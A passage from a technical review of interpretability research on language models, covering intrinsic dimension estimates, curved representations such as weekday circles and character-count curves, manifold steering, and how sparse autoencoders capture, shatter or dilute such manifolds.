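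Osman and colleagues tested this with 11 levels of vocabulary, six values of K and eight models, and the switch occurred where the formula predicted. Replacing GRIDE with MLE did not move it. Samples with fewer different nouns gave higher estimates within single words and lower estimates between words. The clustering weakened in the last layers, where as few as 20 to 40% of neighbours were the same word in the most varied samples, but this was still far above chance.

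The middle-layer peak appeared both within words and between them, so it does not depend on mixing the two. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only in samples near the switch, and Osman and colleagues regard it as an artefact. Mabrok's sample probably mixes the two, because it includes every token in the passages. A common word such as "the" has many copies of itself nearby, while a rare word may have none. The peak of about 20 would then be an average over two kinds of neighbourhood.

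### Twenty dimensions and sixty-four latents

SAEs for large language models often use 64 or more active latents, about three times the dimension estimated with TwoNN. None of the studies above compares its estimates with the number of active latents in an SAE, so the explanations below are inferences from how the two methods work.

Part of the gap may come from the difference between intrinsic and span dimension, since a fixed group of atoms has to cover a curve's whole span. If an activation were the sum of points on 20 curves that each bend through three dimensions, its local intrinsic dimension would be 20, but an SAE might need about 60 active latents. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), a review of work on brain recordings, makes a similar distinction.

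The two numbers also measure different things. A dimension estimate counts the ways a vector differs from its neighbours, while an SAE has to reconstruct the whole vector. If an activation and all its neighbours come from the word "bank" in texts about money, the features for the word and the topic are the same in all of them, so they add nothing to the local dimension, but each may need an active latent. The same is true of any feature that is either fully on or fully off.

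Estimator bias could also explain much of the gap between the measured dimensions and the number of latents SAEs use. TwoNN and MLE both underestimate high dimensions, so an estimate of 20 might come from data with 40 or 60 dimensions. Differences in sampling also widen the gap. SAEs usually train on tokens from every position in billions of words of varied text, whereas several of the dimension studies used only last tokens, and one used templated prompts. An SAE trained on the last tokens of multiple-choice questions might well need fewer latents.

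Finally, the active count depends on how the researcher sets up training, so it doesn't measure dimension. Allowing more active latents nearly always reduces the reconstruction error, even if the extra ones only fit noise or approximate a curve with straight lines. Neither an active count of 64 nor a TwoNN estimate of 20 shows that an activation has that many underlying coordinates.

Applying both methods to the same activations would help distinguish these explanations. If curvature is the main cause, vectors that share nearly all their active latents should differ along far fewer directions than they have active latents. If bias is the main cause, artificial data known to have 64 dimensions, with the same sample size and a similar spread of variance, should also give an estimate near 20.

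### Whether good reconstruction is evidence

SAEs explain much more of the variance in real activations than they could if the vectors pointed in random directions. This doesn't show that activations have low-dimensional structure, since they could be far from uniform simply by varying more in some directions than in others.

A better control would use artificial vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. These vectors have the same principal components and variance along each, but no curves, clusters or sparse features. They fill the whole space unless some of the variances are exactly zero. Suppose the variances along 4,096 principal directions are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first 64 directions then hold 53% of the variance. An SAE with 64 active latents can explain at least as much as those 64 directions, and probably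 more, because it can choose different latents for different inputs. So an SAE could explain well over half the variance of a cloud whose intrinsic dimension is 4,096.

The SAE's error on real activations is informative only when compared with its error on the matched Gaussian vectors. Without that comparison, we can't interpret the floor of about 19% unexplained variance that Gao and colleagues extrapolated for GPT-4, because much of the other 81% might follow from the covariance alone. Even a large difference between the two errors would not show that the activations lie near a manifold, because activations built from a few unrelated directions, each either on or off, would also be much easier for an SAE to reconstruct than their Gaussian counterparts.

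Comparing a trained language model with a random one instead tests whether an SAE's results depend on what the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of them with random weights. Across model sizes and layers, the two sets of SAEs had similar automated scores for how well a language model could explain their latents, and broadly similar measures of SAE quality.

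A randomly weighted transformer has learned no concepts, but when it receives real text, it still gives different occurrences of the same word related vectors, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to explain. The result shows that good reconstruction and high explanation scores can both come from structure already present in the text, so neither is good evidence that a model has learned to arrange a concept along a smooth surface. Trained activations may still have structure of their own.

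How estimated dimension varies across layers depends on training. Joshi and colleagues examined saved training checkpoints of Pythia models on arithmetic prompts and found that the rise and fall in estimated dimension across layers emerged as the models learned.

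## Concepts represented as curves and surfaces

A layer's intrinsic dimension does not show how the model arranges any one concept within it, so researchers collect activations that differ mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week or the number of characters so far on a line, and examine the shape they form. They have found circles, arcs and twisting curves. It is harder to establish that such a shape is a continuum that the model uses, because a few separate points can look just as orderly.

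### When a feature has more than one dimension

A place on a map takes two numbers, but a model could store latitude and longitude as two unrelated one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore ask whether a feature splits into simpler parts. They define a feature as a function that assigns a short vector to each input in some set, and they call the feature active on those inputs. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates divide into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

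1. The groups are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might behave this way.
2. The distribution is a mixture of two parts that don't overlap, and in one of them b is always zero, so a alone describes it. Breeds of dog would fit if each breed had its own perpendicular direction, since a poodle has nothing along the direction for beagles.

A full circle meets neither condition. Its two coordinates depend on each other however the circle is rotated, since if one is 1, the other has to be 0. No straight line meets the circle at more than two points.

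Real data rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where zero means the two are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to some straight line, where "close" means within a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

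Seven separate points, such as the days of the week, can score well on the mixture index. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle, no band could hold more than two of them, or 29%. If each day instead had its own perpendicular direction, six of the seven would have no component along Monday's direction, so one band would hold 86% of the points. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not require a continuum.

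### Circles of days and months

To search for irreducible features without choosing the concepts in advance, Engels and colleagues grouped the atoms of trained SAEs by angle. In the simplest version, they linked any two atoms whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. If an SAE uses many atoms for one plane, some of them must lie at small angles to each other, so the atoms for a circular feature should end up in the same cluster. The researchers then rebuilt the activations using only one cluster's atoms, skipping inputs that activated none of them, and examined the principal components of the result.

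In GPT-2 small, this method found clusters in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, it found such clusters for days and months. The three GPT-2 clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score combining the two indices. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples. They might have failed to recognise some, the clustering might have missed others, or such features might be rare.

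Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles of weekdays and months, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. For each model, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the day's activation to a circle, with each day at its calendar angle. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

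The plane found by clustering SAE atoms was nearly as effective at changing the model's answer as one fitted to the task. Engels and colleagues measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the fitted plane gave −2.58 and the SAE plane −2.01. When they applied the same planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. The circle is therefore unlikely to be only a by-product of fitting a map to 49 prompts.

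These interventions show that a day's position in the plane can determine the model's answer, but not that the model computes the answer by adding angles. GPT-2 also has these circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as guessing would get right. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

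### Features that add and scale

Circular features seem to contradict the linear representation hypothesis if it requires every feature to be one-dimensional. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the usual statement of the hypothesis conflates this requirement with a second claim, that features behave linearly, meaning that their vectors add together and scale with strength. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, because researchers would have to rethink how to interpret a model's weights if it failed, whereas most methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this second sense.

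*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) still represents activations as a sum of scaled directions but lets each direction depend on the feature's value, so a weekday feature has different directions for Tuesday and Friday. This model differs from the additive mixture of manifolds only in separating a feature's strength from its direction.

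Scaling by strength restricts the shapes a feature can form. It turns every point on the feature's manifold into a ray from the origin, so only a change of angle can change the meaning. As the strength falls to zero, the whole manifold shrinks to a single point. A circle therefore sweeps out a cone as its strength varies (or a flat disc, if its centre is the origin). This is consistent with the cone that Engels and colleagues observed.

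On its own, each ray acts like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. A linear classifier can detect Tuesday, and adding Tuesday's vector can push the model towards Tuesday, whether or not the days form a circle. Olah concludes that such successes support linearity in the second sense but do not show that features are one-dimensional. They also leave open whether the days are one feature or seven related ones. He suggests that continuity would favour one feature, for example if a model represented midnight on Tuesday at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday.

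In a similar earlier test, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the seven days. Activations for the early phrases lay closer to the previous day, and those for the late phrases lay closer to the next. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

### Why a curve would bend through extra dimensions

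Modell and colleagues offer a theory of how such curves arise. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of years between two dates. They assume that each value has its own unit vector, that this correspondence is continuous, and that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of d².

The squared distance between two unit vectors u and v is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For small d, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, so

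‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d.

The main theorem follows from adding up many small steps. The length of any path along the curve equals the length of the matching path through the concept's values, multiplied by the constant √(−2g′(0)). For example, if similarity falls as 1 − 0.02d², each unit of distance in the concept corresponds to 0.2 units of length along the curve.

The theorem determines lengths but not the overall shape. Since all the vectors have length one, the curve lies on a sphere and cannot be straight. If similarity falls rapidly as years get further apart, the curve must also span more dimensions. For example, if any two years at least a decade apart had a cosine similarity of zero, the ten vectors for 1900, 1910 and so on up to 1990 would all be perpendicular to each other. The curve would then have a span dimension of at least 10, although its intrinsic dimension is 1.

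Modell and colleagues also give a computational reason for curves to bend, which is that later layers may need many functions of the value a curve represents. A later layer can recover a value z from a simple arc by taking a weighted sum of coordinates. Recovering z², z³ and every other polynomial up to order p in the same way requires the curve to span more dimensions, p + 2 in their construction.

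They checked the theory on colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 that Engels and colleagues had extracted with an SAE. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years. It became proportional, with a correlation of 0.99, when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are about six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The correlation was 0.97 for dates, and the support was weaker for colours.

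The years give good evidence of order but weaker evidence for the theorem, because Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed, and some monotonic scale will make almost any ordered curve fit. For the colours and dates, the distances matched only after they dropped all but the first few principal components, and the dropped components often had clear structure. Olah had warned against dismissing such components as noise, since they may keep points on the curve at the right distances.

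### A curve for counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, constructs and uses one curve to break lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model has to compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. In their main example, each line holds 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, " aluminum.", needs ten more, so the model should start a new line.

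In one experiment, researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged a model's layer 2 activations at each character count from 1 to 150 within a line. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve that looked somewhat like a helix in the first three principal components, and six components captured 95% of the variance among them. A linear regression could still predict the character count with an R² of 0.985, so a successful linear probe does not establish that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

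The twists make sense as a compromise. The model needs to distinguish nearby counts, which would be easiest if each count had its own perpendicular direction, but that would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would need only one, but some vectors would have to be very long to keep the 150 positions far enough apart. A curve that bends through six dimensions separates neighbouring counts while keeping the vectors at similar lengths. The bending also makes the cosine similarity between two counts ripple, falling below zero and then rising above it again as the counts move apart. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this ripple by taking vectors on a circle that were similar only to their neighbours and projecting them from 150 dimensions to five.

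Extra dimensions also let a model compare two quantities by rotation. As a simplified example, suppose the model places a count i at angle αi on a circle and a line width k at angle αk. The dot product of the two vectors is cos(α(i − k)), which is largest when the count equals the width. Rotating one circle by a fixed angle moves the peak to a few characters before the end of the line, whatever the width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, their product would keep growing with the count.

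Gurnee and colleagues found that some attention heads, which compare tokens and move information between them, have weights that twist the curve for character count until it lines up with the curve for line width at a small offset. Several heads use different offsets, and together they produce a finer estimate of the characters remaining. Near the end of the network, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real data, this boundary reached an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

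Interventions supported this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's position within that subspace with the average position for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

Ten learned features, each active over a range of counts, approximated the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of one object. The curve makes the rotation much easier to see, but they could draw it only because they already knew which quantity to average over. They expect drawing such a curve to be difficult for concepts that are harder to put on a scale. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping setup on openly available models and also found SAE latents that respond to a limited range of positions.

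### Steering along fitted curves

Bhalla and colleagues extended the search to several concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote templates in which one word or number varied, recorded layer 19 activations and applied PCA. Ages, temperatures, days and colours all formed curved shapes with similar values close together. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as a second coordinate. The researchers then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly when it had to name a colour from its numerical code or describe a temperature.

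Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared such curves with a model's answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which is also a loop for weekdays because the model gives most of its probability to one day and much of the rest to neighbouring days. Several of the researchers, like several of Bhalla's co-authors, work at the interpretability company Goodfire.

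They then compared the distance between each pair of values along the activation curve with the distance along the output curve. The table also shows the correlation for straight-line distances between the same activations.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

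Wurgaft and colleagues point out that such a match is not guaranteed, because a smooth path through activation space could have produced erratic changes in output. They tested this by replacing the activation with 50 successive points on a path between two of a concept's values. When the path followed the activation curve, probability passed through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On a straight path, it jumped between values that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the concept's values. When they searched for activations that would make the output follow its own curve, the activations they found bent along the activation curve.

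This is good evidence that straight-line steering can take activations into regions the model handles badly. It is weaker evidence for a continuum. The fitted curve from Monday to Thursday goes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it would produce an orderly sequence of answers even if those averages were isolated points.

### From a picture to a manifold

Vectors can form a circle in a PCA plot even when much of their variance lies outside the plotted plane. Suppose the vectors for the seven days of the week have length one, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and all other pairs are perpendicular. After the mean is subtracted, these vectors span six dimensions, and the first two principal components hold only 51% of their variance. Plotted on those two components, the days still form a regular heptagon in calendar order. The same happens whenever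 the similarity between two days depends only on how many days apart they are and falls steadily with that number. Training text could produce such a pattern if people mention neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, in similar contexts. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite two studies that trace circular arrangements to statistics of this kind.

Templates make the structure even clearer because they hold nearly everything fixed except the concept. The number of values also matters. Seven points always fit in six dimensions, so their fit is not evidence of low-dimensional structure, but it is informative that the points for 150 character counts almost fit in six dimensions.

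Gupta and colleagues directly tested whether the arcs between weekdays are meaningful in a model's computation. Using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the day's activation around the fitted circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 produced the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues had reported, because layer 28 is close to the output and a gradual change there turns almost directly into a gradual change in probabilities. Steering at layer 2 also produced stepwise changes on Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic prompts.

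Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. For changes along the circle, the effect was 3.7 times as large between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like seven spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had linked low sensitivity to the activations a model normally produces, so they interpreted the spokes as seven separate states. When they averaged over all directions, the contrast fell to 12% in Llama and about 1% in GPT-2 XL. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify normal activations.

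Gupta and colleagues' time-of-day experiment bears on Olah's midnight example. They recorded activations for sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the days. Late times shifted activations towards the next day, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a time-of-day direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

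When sentences expressed doubt about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed on the spoke of one of the two days and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain, so they did not fill the arcs either. This fits Olah's idea that length represents strength and angle represents meaning. The result is clearest for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, where an intermediate point would be most natural, the spokes are too close together to separate the two groups cleanly.

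In ordinary web text, the surrounding words mostly shifted the whole circle of days rather than moving days around it. Activations for the same day varied by 0.65 of the circle's radius, which seemed to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues swapped all seven days into each of 32,799 excerpts and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the variation to 0.23 of the radius and left seven distinct clusters.

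Together, these results weaken the interpretation of the weekday circle as continuous. They are compatible with the causal experiments of Engels and colleagues, which moved activations from one day to another and so required only seven meaningful points. The results do not show whether other concepts are represented continuously, since weekdays have only seven values and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

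Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and they leave open whether it will prove to be the right name. The word suits character counts better than weekdays. Character counts are also discrete, but classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from single activations were typically off by about five, so the activations for neighbouring counts must overlap. In an SAE's training data, activations for character counts would therefore form something close to an unbroken curve, while those for weekdays would form seven clusters.

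## How sparse autoencoders represent curved features

An SAE reconstructs activations by adding fixed directions, so it can follow a curve in several ways. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten features each covered a stretch of the curve for character counts, but a few latents acting as coordinates could have reconstructed the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues define three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold and test which of them trained SAEs use, first on artificial manifolds and then on concepts in Llama 3.1 8B.

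### Capture, shattering and dilution

Let M be a manifold with span dimension k_M (k without a subscript is still the active count). An SAE captures M at precision ε if one fixed set S of at most k_M latents satisfies

‖x − (sum of zᵢ(x)aᵢ over all i in S)‖ ≤ ε for every x on M,

where zᵢ(x) is the value of latent i on input x and aᵢ is its atom. The same few latents have to work everywhere on the manifold, so their values act as coordinates.

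If more than k_M latents respond to M, different latents can represent different parts of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Tiling is called shattering when the sets of latents active in different regions hardly overlap. In the clearest case, one latent covers each region, much as a place cell in the hippocampus fires in one part of an animal's surroundings. The number of latents then depends on the manifold's size, not its span dimension. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and neighbouring points share most of them, but no group of k_M latents reconstructs the whole manifold. The total number of latents involved is often about ten times k_M.

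A sparse autoencoder captures a circle when two latents act as coordinates at every angle. It would shatter the circle if it used twelve latents that each cover a 30-degree arc. It would dilute the circle if it used twenty-four latents spaced 15 degrees apart, each active over a 150-degree arc. Ten latents would then be active at any point, and moving 15 degrees around the circle would replace only one of them.

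### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, low reconstruction error implies capture. Suppose that k_M of the SAE's atoms span the flat subspace containing M. Let μ be the coherence of the whole set of atoms, which Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define as the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length one. If

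μ < 1/(2k_M − 1)

and the reconstruction error on M is at most λ, then an idealised sparse code captures M at a precision proportional to λ.

For k_M = 2, as for a circle, the limit of 1/3 means that the lines along any two atoms must cross at more than 70.5 degrees. For k_M = 3, as for a sphere or a helix, the limit is 1/5 and the angle is 78.5 degrees. The condition applies to every pair of atoms, including pairs unrelated to M, because an atom very similar to a correct one could replace it in the code.

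The example of a thousand circles failed this condition because ten circles were active at once. The condition is much easier to meet when only one manifold is active at a time. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine would typically be about 0.1, well below 1/5. But the atoms an SAE learns are not random. Engels and colleagues found the circles of weekdays and months by looking for atoms with high cosine similarity, so some trained SAEs probably violate the condition on the manifolds of interest.

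### A circle centred at the origin

The proof of the theorem absorbs the manifold's offset into the decoder bias and works with centred points, so a full circle surrounds the origin. It also allows negative coefficients, but a standard SAE's latents are never negative. Two atoms with non-negative coefficients can reach only the wedge between them, which is always narrower than 180 degrees. Even with the best placement, they leave at least a quarter of the circle's variance unexplained, or about 45% if their absolute cosine similarity is below 1/3.

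Adding a third atom in the plane can let the SAE reconstruct the whole circle, but any three lines in a plane include two that cross at 60 degrees or less, so the coherence is at least 1/2. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart have a coherence of exactly 1/2, and a pair of opposed atoms, u and −u, has a coherence of 1. A non-negative SAE therefore cannot both meet the condition and reconstruct a whole centred circle from atoms in its plane.

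The same conflict arises in higher dimensions. Surrounding a point in k_M dimensions takes at least k_M + 1 atoms, and at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 1/k_M or more, which exceeds the limit of 1/(2k_M − 1) whenever k_M is greater than 1. For a sphere, the best arrangement places four atoms at the corners of a tetrahedron. Their absolute cosines are 1/3, above the limit of 1/5. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same group, notes that ReLU confines a group of latents to a cone, although the manifold may need the full subspace.

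A circle centred away from the origin is easier to represent with non-negative codes. Three perpendicular atoms can reach every point in the corner between them. This corner contains any circle that is centred on its diagonal and perpendicular to it, provided the centre is at least 1.41 radii from the origin. The direction of the centre adds a dimension, so the relevant limit is 1/5, which perpendicular atoms easily meet. Real circles may well keep such an offset, because an SAE has only one decoder bias and cannot centre many manifolds at once. The theorem can therefore describe non-negative codes for short arcs and for circles far enough from the origin, but not for the centred circle used in its proof.

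### From an ideal search to a trained encoder

In their proof, Bhalla and colleagues keep the trained SAE's atoms but replace its encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the atom that best matches the part of the input not yet explained, then refits the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far. This separates the quality of the atoms from the behaviour of any particular encoder.

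The guarantee depends on this search. When an SAE has more atoms than dimensions, some combinations of atoms cancel to zero, and adding such a combination to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A code can therefore have low error without using the k_M right atoms. With 64 active latents and a manifold that spans three dimensions, many other codes are possible.

A trained encoder also finds worse sparse codes than the best search does. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) call this shortfall the amortisation gap. They consider inputs made from any K of N features, with K at least 2, in a space with fewer than N dimensions but enough for an ideal method to recover the features. They prove that an encoder made of one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity always has a gap on such inputs. The encoder's N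 scores are linear functions of the activation, so they can vary in no more directions than the activation does, too few to match every possible sparse code.

They measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. When given the true atoms, an encoder with a hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true codes was nearly 10% higher than the SAE's. Optimising the code separately for each input did better still. The experiments used ReLU encoders, not TopK or JumpReLU, and the theorem concerns all sparse inputs together, so neither the experiments nor the theorem shows how large the gap is on one particular curve. But the recovery theorem only describes what a set of atoms makes possible, and we have to measure whether trained SAEs achieve it.

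### Forty-eight known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on data whose manifolds they knew. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, for 48 manifolds in all: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat discs and line segments. They centred every manifold at the origin, scaled it to the same average size and gave it a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each test input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, with very little noise. They used TopK SAEs with 512 latents and tried nine values of k, from 3 to 25.

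Their main score, the restricted R², measures how well a few latents reconstruct one manifold's contribution to the input. The procedure first selects n atoms. At each step, it picks the atom whose direction explains most of the remaining variance in the true contribution, then removes that direction before picking the next. It keeps the SAE's values for those n latents, sets the others to zero and decodes the result. The score is

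R² = 1 − (squared error of the restricted reconstruction) / (variance of the true contribution).

If a circle has a variance of 1 and reconstructing it with two latents leaves a mean squared error of 0.2, the restricted R² is 0.8. A score near 1 when the number of latents, n, equals the span dimension indicates compact capture.

The scores peaked near k = 4 and fell on either side. At low k, according to Bhalla and colleagues, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and each manifold was shattered across several groups. Dilution occurred at high k, where many redundant latents were active at each point and individual latents became less specific. To track this change, they counted the latents active on at least 10% of a manifold's inputs and measured how widely each latent's active inputs spread over the manifold. Each other manifold is present on only about 6% of those inputs, so the 10% threshold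 should exclude latents that respond to just one of the others.

The evidence is stronger for dilution at high k than for shattering at low k. Only one of the nine settings, k = 3, lies below the peak. Latents shared between unrelated manifolds also do not fit the definition of shattering, in which each latent covers one region of a manifold.

The score peaks at k = 4, which is hard to explain as full capture. The 48 manifolds have an average span dimension of about 2.6, so four active manifolds span 10.5 dimensions on average. With k = 4, the SAE can use only one latent per active manifold, too few to reconstruct most of them exactly. The best score therefore indicates the most compact representation among the settings tested, and full capture should require a k of ten or more.

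The scoring procedure may also score non-negative codes too low. Suppose an SAE perfectly reconstructs a centred circle from four latents with atoms u, −u, v and −v. The procedure might select u first and remove its direction, after which −u explains none of the remaining variance. With n = 2, it would then select v and stop, giving a score of 0.5. Allowing two more atoms need not improve the score, because neither −u nor −v would explain any remaining variance and the procedure might not select them. A low restricted R² can therefore result from omitting opposite atoms as well as from fragmentation.

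In a later toy experiment by Fel and colleagues, a TopK SAE scored about 0.53 at reconstructing individual manifolds, while designs that allow signed values within a group of latents scored 0.93 to 0.97. Fel and colleagues attribute the SAE's low score to shattering, but some of the difference could also come from its restriction to non-negative values.

The 48-manifold test is also easier than it looks because the manifolds are not in superposition. Their span dimensions add up to 126, just below the space's 128, so a linear map could in principle separate them all exactly. Language models may represent far more concepts in each layer, which would make separation harder.

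### Trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B

For the experiment on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They used five types of SAE: standard ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which organises its latents into nested groups of increasing size. The SAEs had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer's 4,096 dimensions. The number of active latents was 64, 128 or 256, except in the standard SAEs, where the penalty's weight controlled sparsity.

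The analysis covered only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in held-out activations. Sixteen of the 25 passed, and the other nine explained between 84.1% and 84.9%. The test concepts included the ages, temperatures, colours and weekdays that had formed curved shapes in PCA plots, as well as years, places, formality, sentence length and political bias.

The restricted R², averaged over concepts and SAEs, rose with the number of latents allowed and levelled off only when that number was well above the span dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute these manifolds. Plots of the reconstructions support this, since each added latent filled in a roughly straight piece of the curve until the pieces covered it.

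The plateau's existence is more certain than how far it lies beyond the span dimension. Fel and colleagues knew each manifold's exact contribution in the artificial data, but they point out that the underlying factors of real activations are unobserved, so recovery can be judged only indirectly. The weekday prompts, for example, also varied in the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that nearly all the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the days, so some of the extra latents may describe the hour. The procedure's bias against opposed atoms could also delay the plateau. Because the curve is an average, it does not show whether a few SAEs captured a few concepts compactly.

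The behaviour of individual latents provides separate evidence. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of its own work, gives an example from the temperature manifold. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end, and another, for extreme heat, at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the latents belong to one scale. However, a non-negative code for a centred straight line also needs one latent for each direction, so two latents at opposite ends do not prove dilution.

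The years manifold consisted of 199 years, each placed in the sentence "The date is [year]". Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten strongest latents of each SAE against the year. Responses rose and fell smoothly across the years, and several latents responded to the same years. Most SAEs had latents for the final digit, which were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

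A latent active for 1908, 1918, 1928 and so on responds to about 20 separate places along the curve rather than to one region. Combined with a decade latent, it can identify a single year. Ten latents for digits and 20 for decades could therefore label 200 years, which would take 200 latents with one per year. The pattern may partly reflect tokenization. The experiment recorded activations at the last token, which for "1998" is "8" because Llama 3's tokenizer splits digits into groups of up to three.

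For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space of the activations' first three principal components, passed them through each SAE and coloured each point by its most active latent. The coloured regions corresponded to individual days. As Hindupur and colleagues had predicted, the TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while the L1 SAEs divided it with flat boundaries.

Colouring points by their most active latent divides the space into regions under any of the three regimes. For example, a circle reconstructed from u, −u, v and −v would appear as four quarters. The match between regions and days is more informative, because coordinate latents would not be expected to line up with the days. But if Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays form seven separate states, seven latents, one for each day, may describe the model accurately rather than fragment a continuous circle.

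To study why training produces this arrangement, Michaud and two co-authors (2025) modeled how SAEs divide their latents among features.

### Grouping latents by how they fire

If many latents share a manifold, a researcher who does not already know the concept needs a way to find the group. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of which latents are active together. Raw counts are misleading, because a latent that is active on most inputs coincides with almost everything. They therefore write sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnets:

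p(s) ∝ exp( sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents ).

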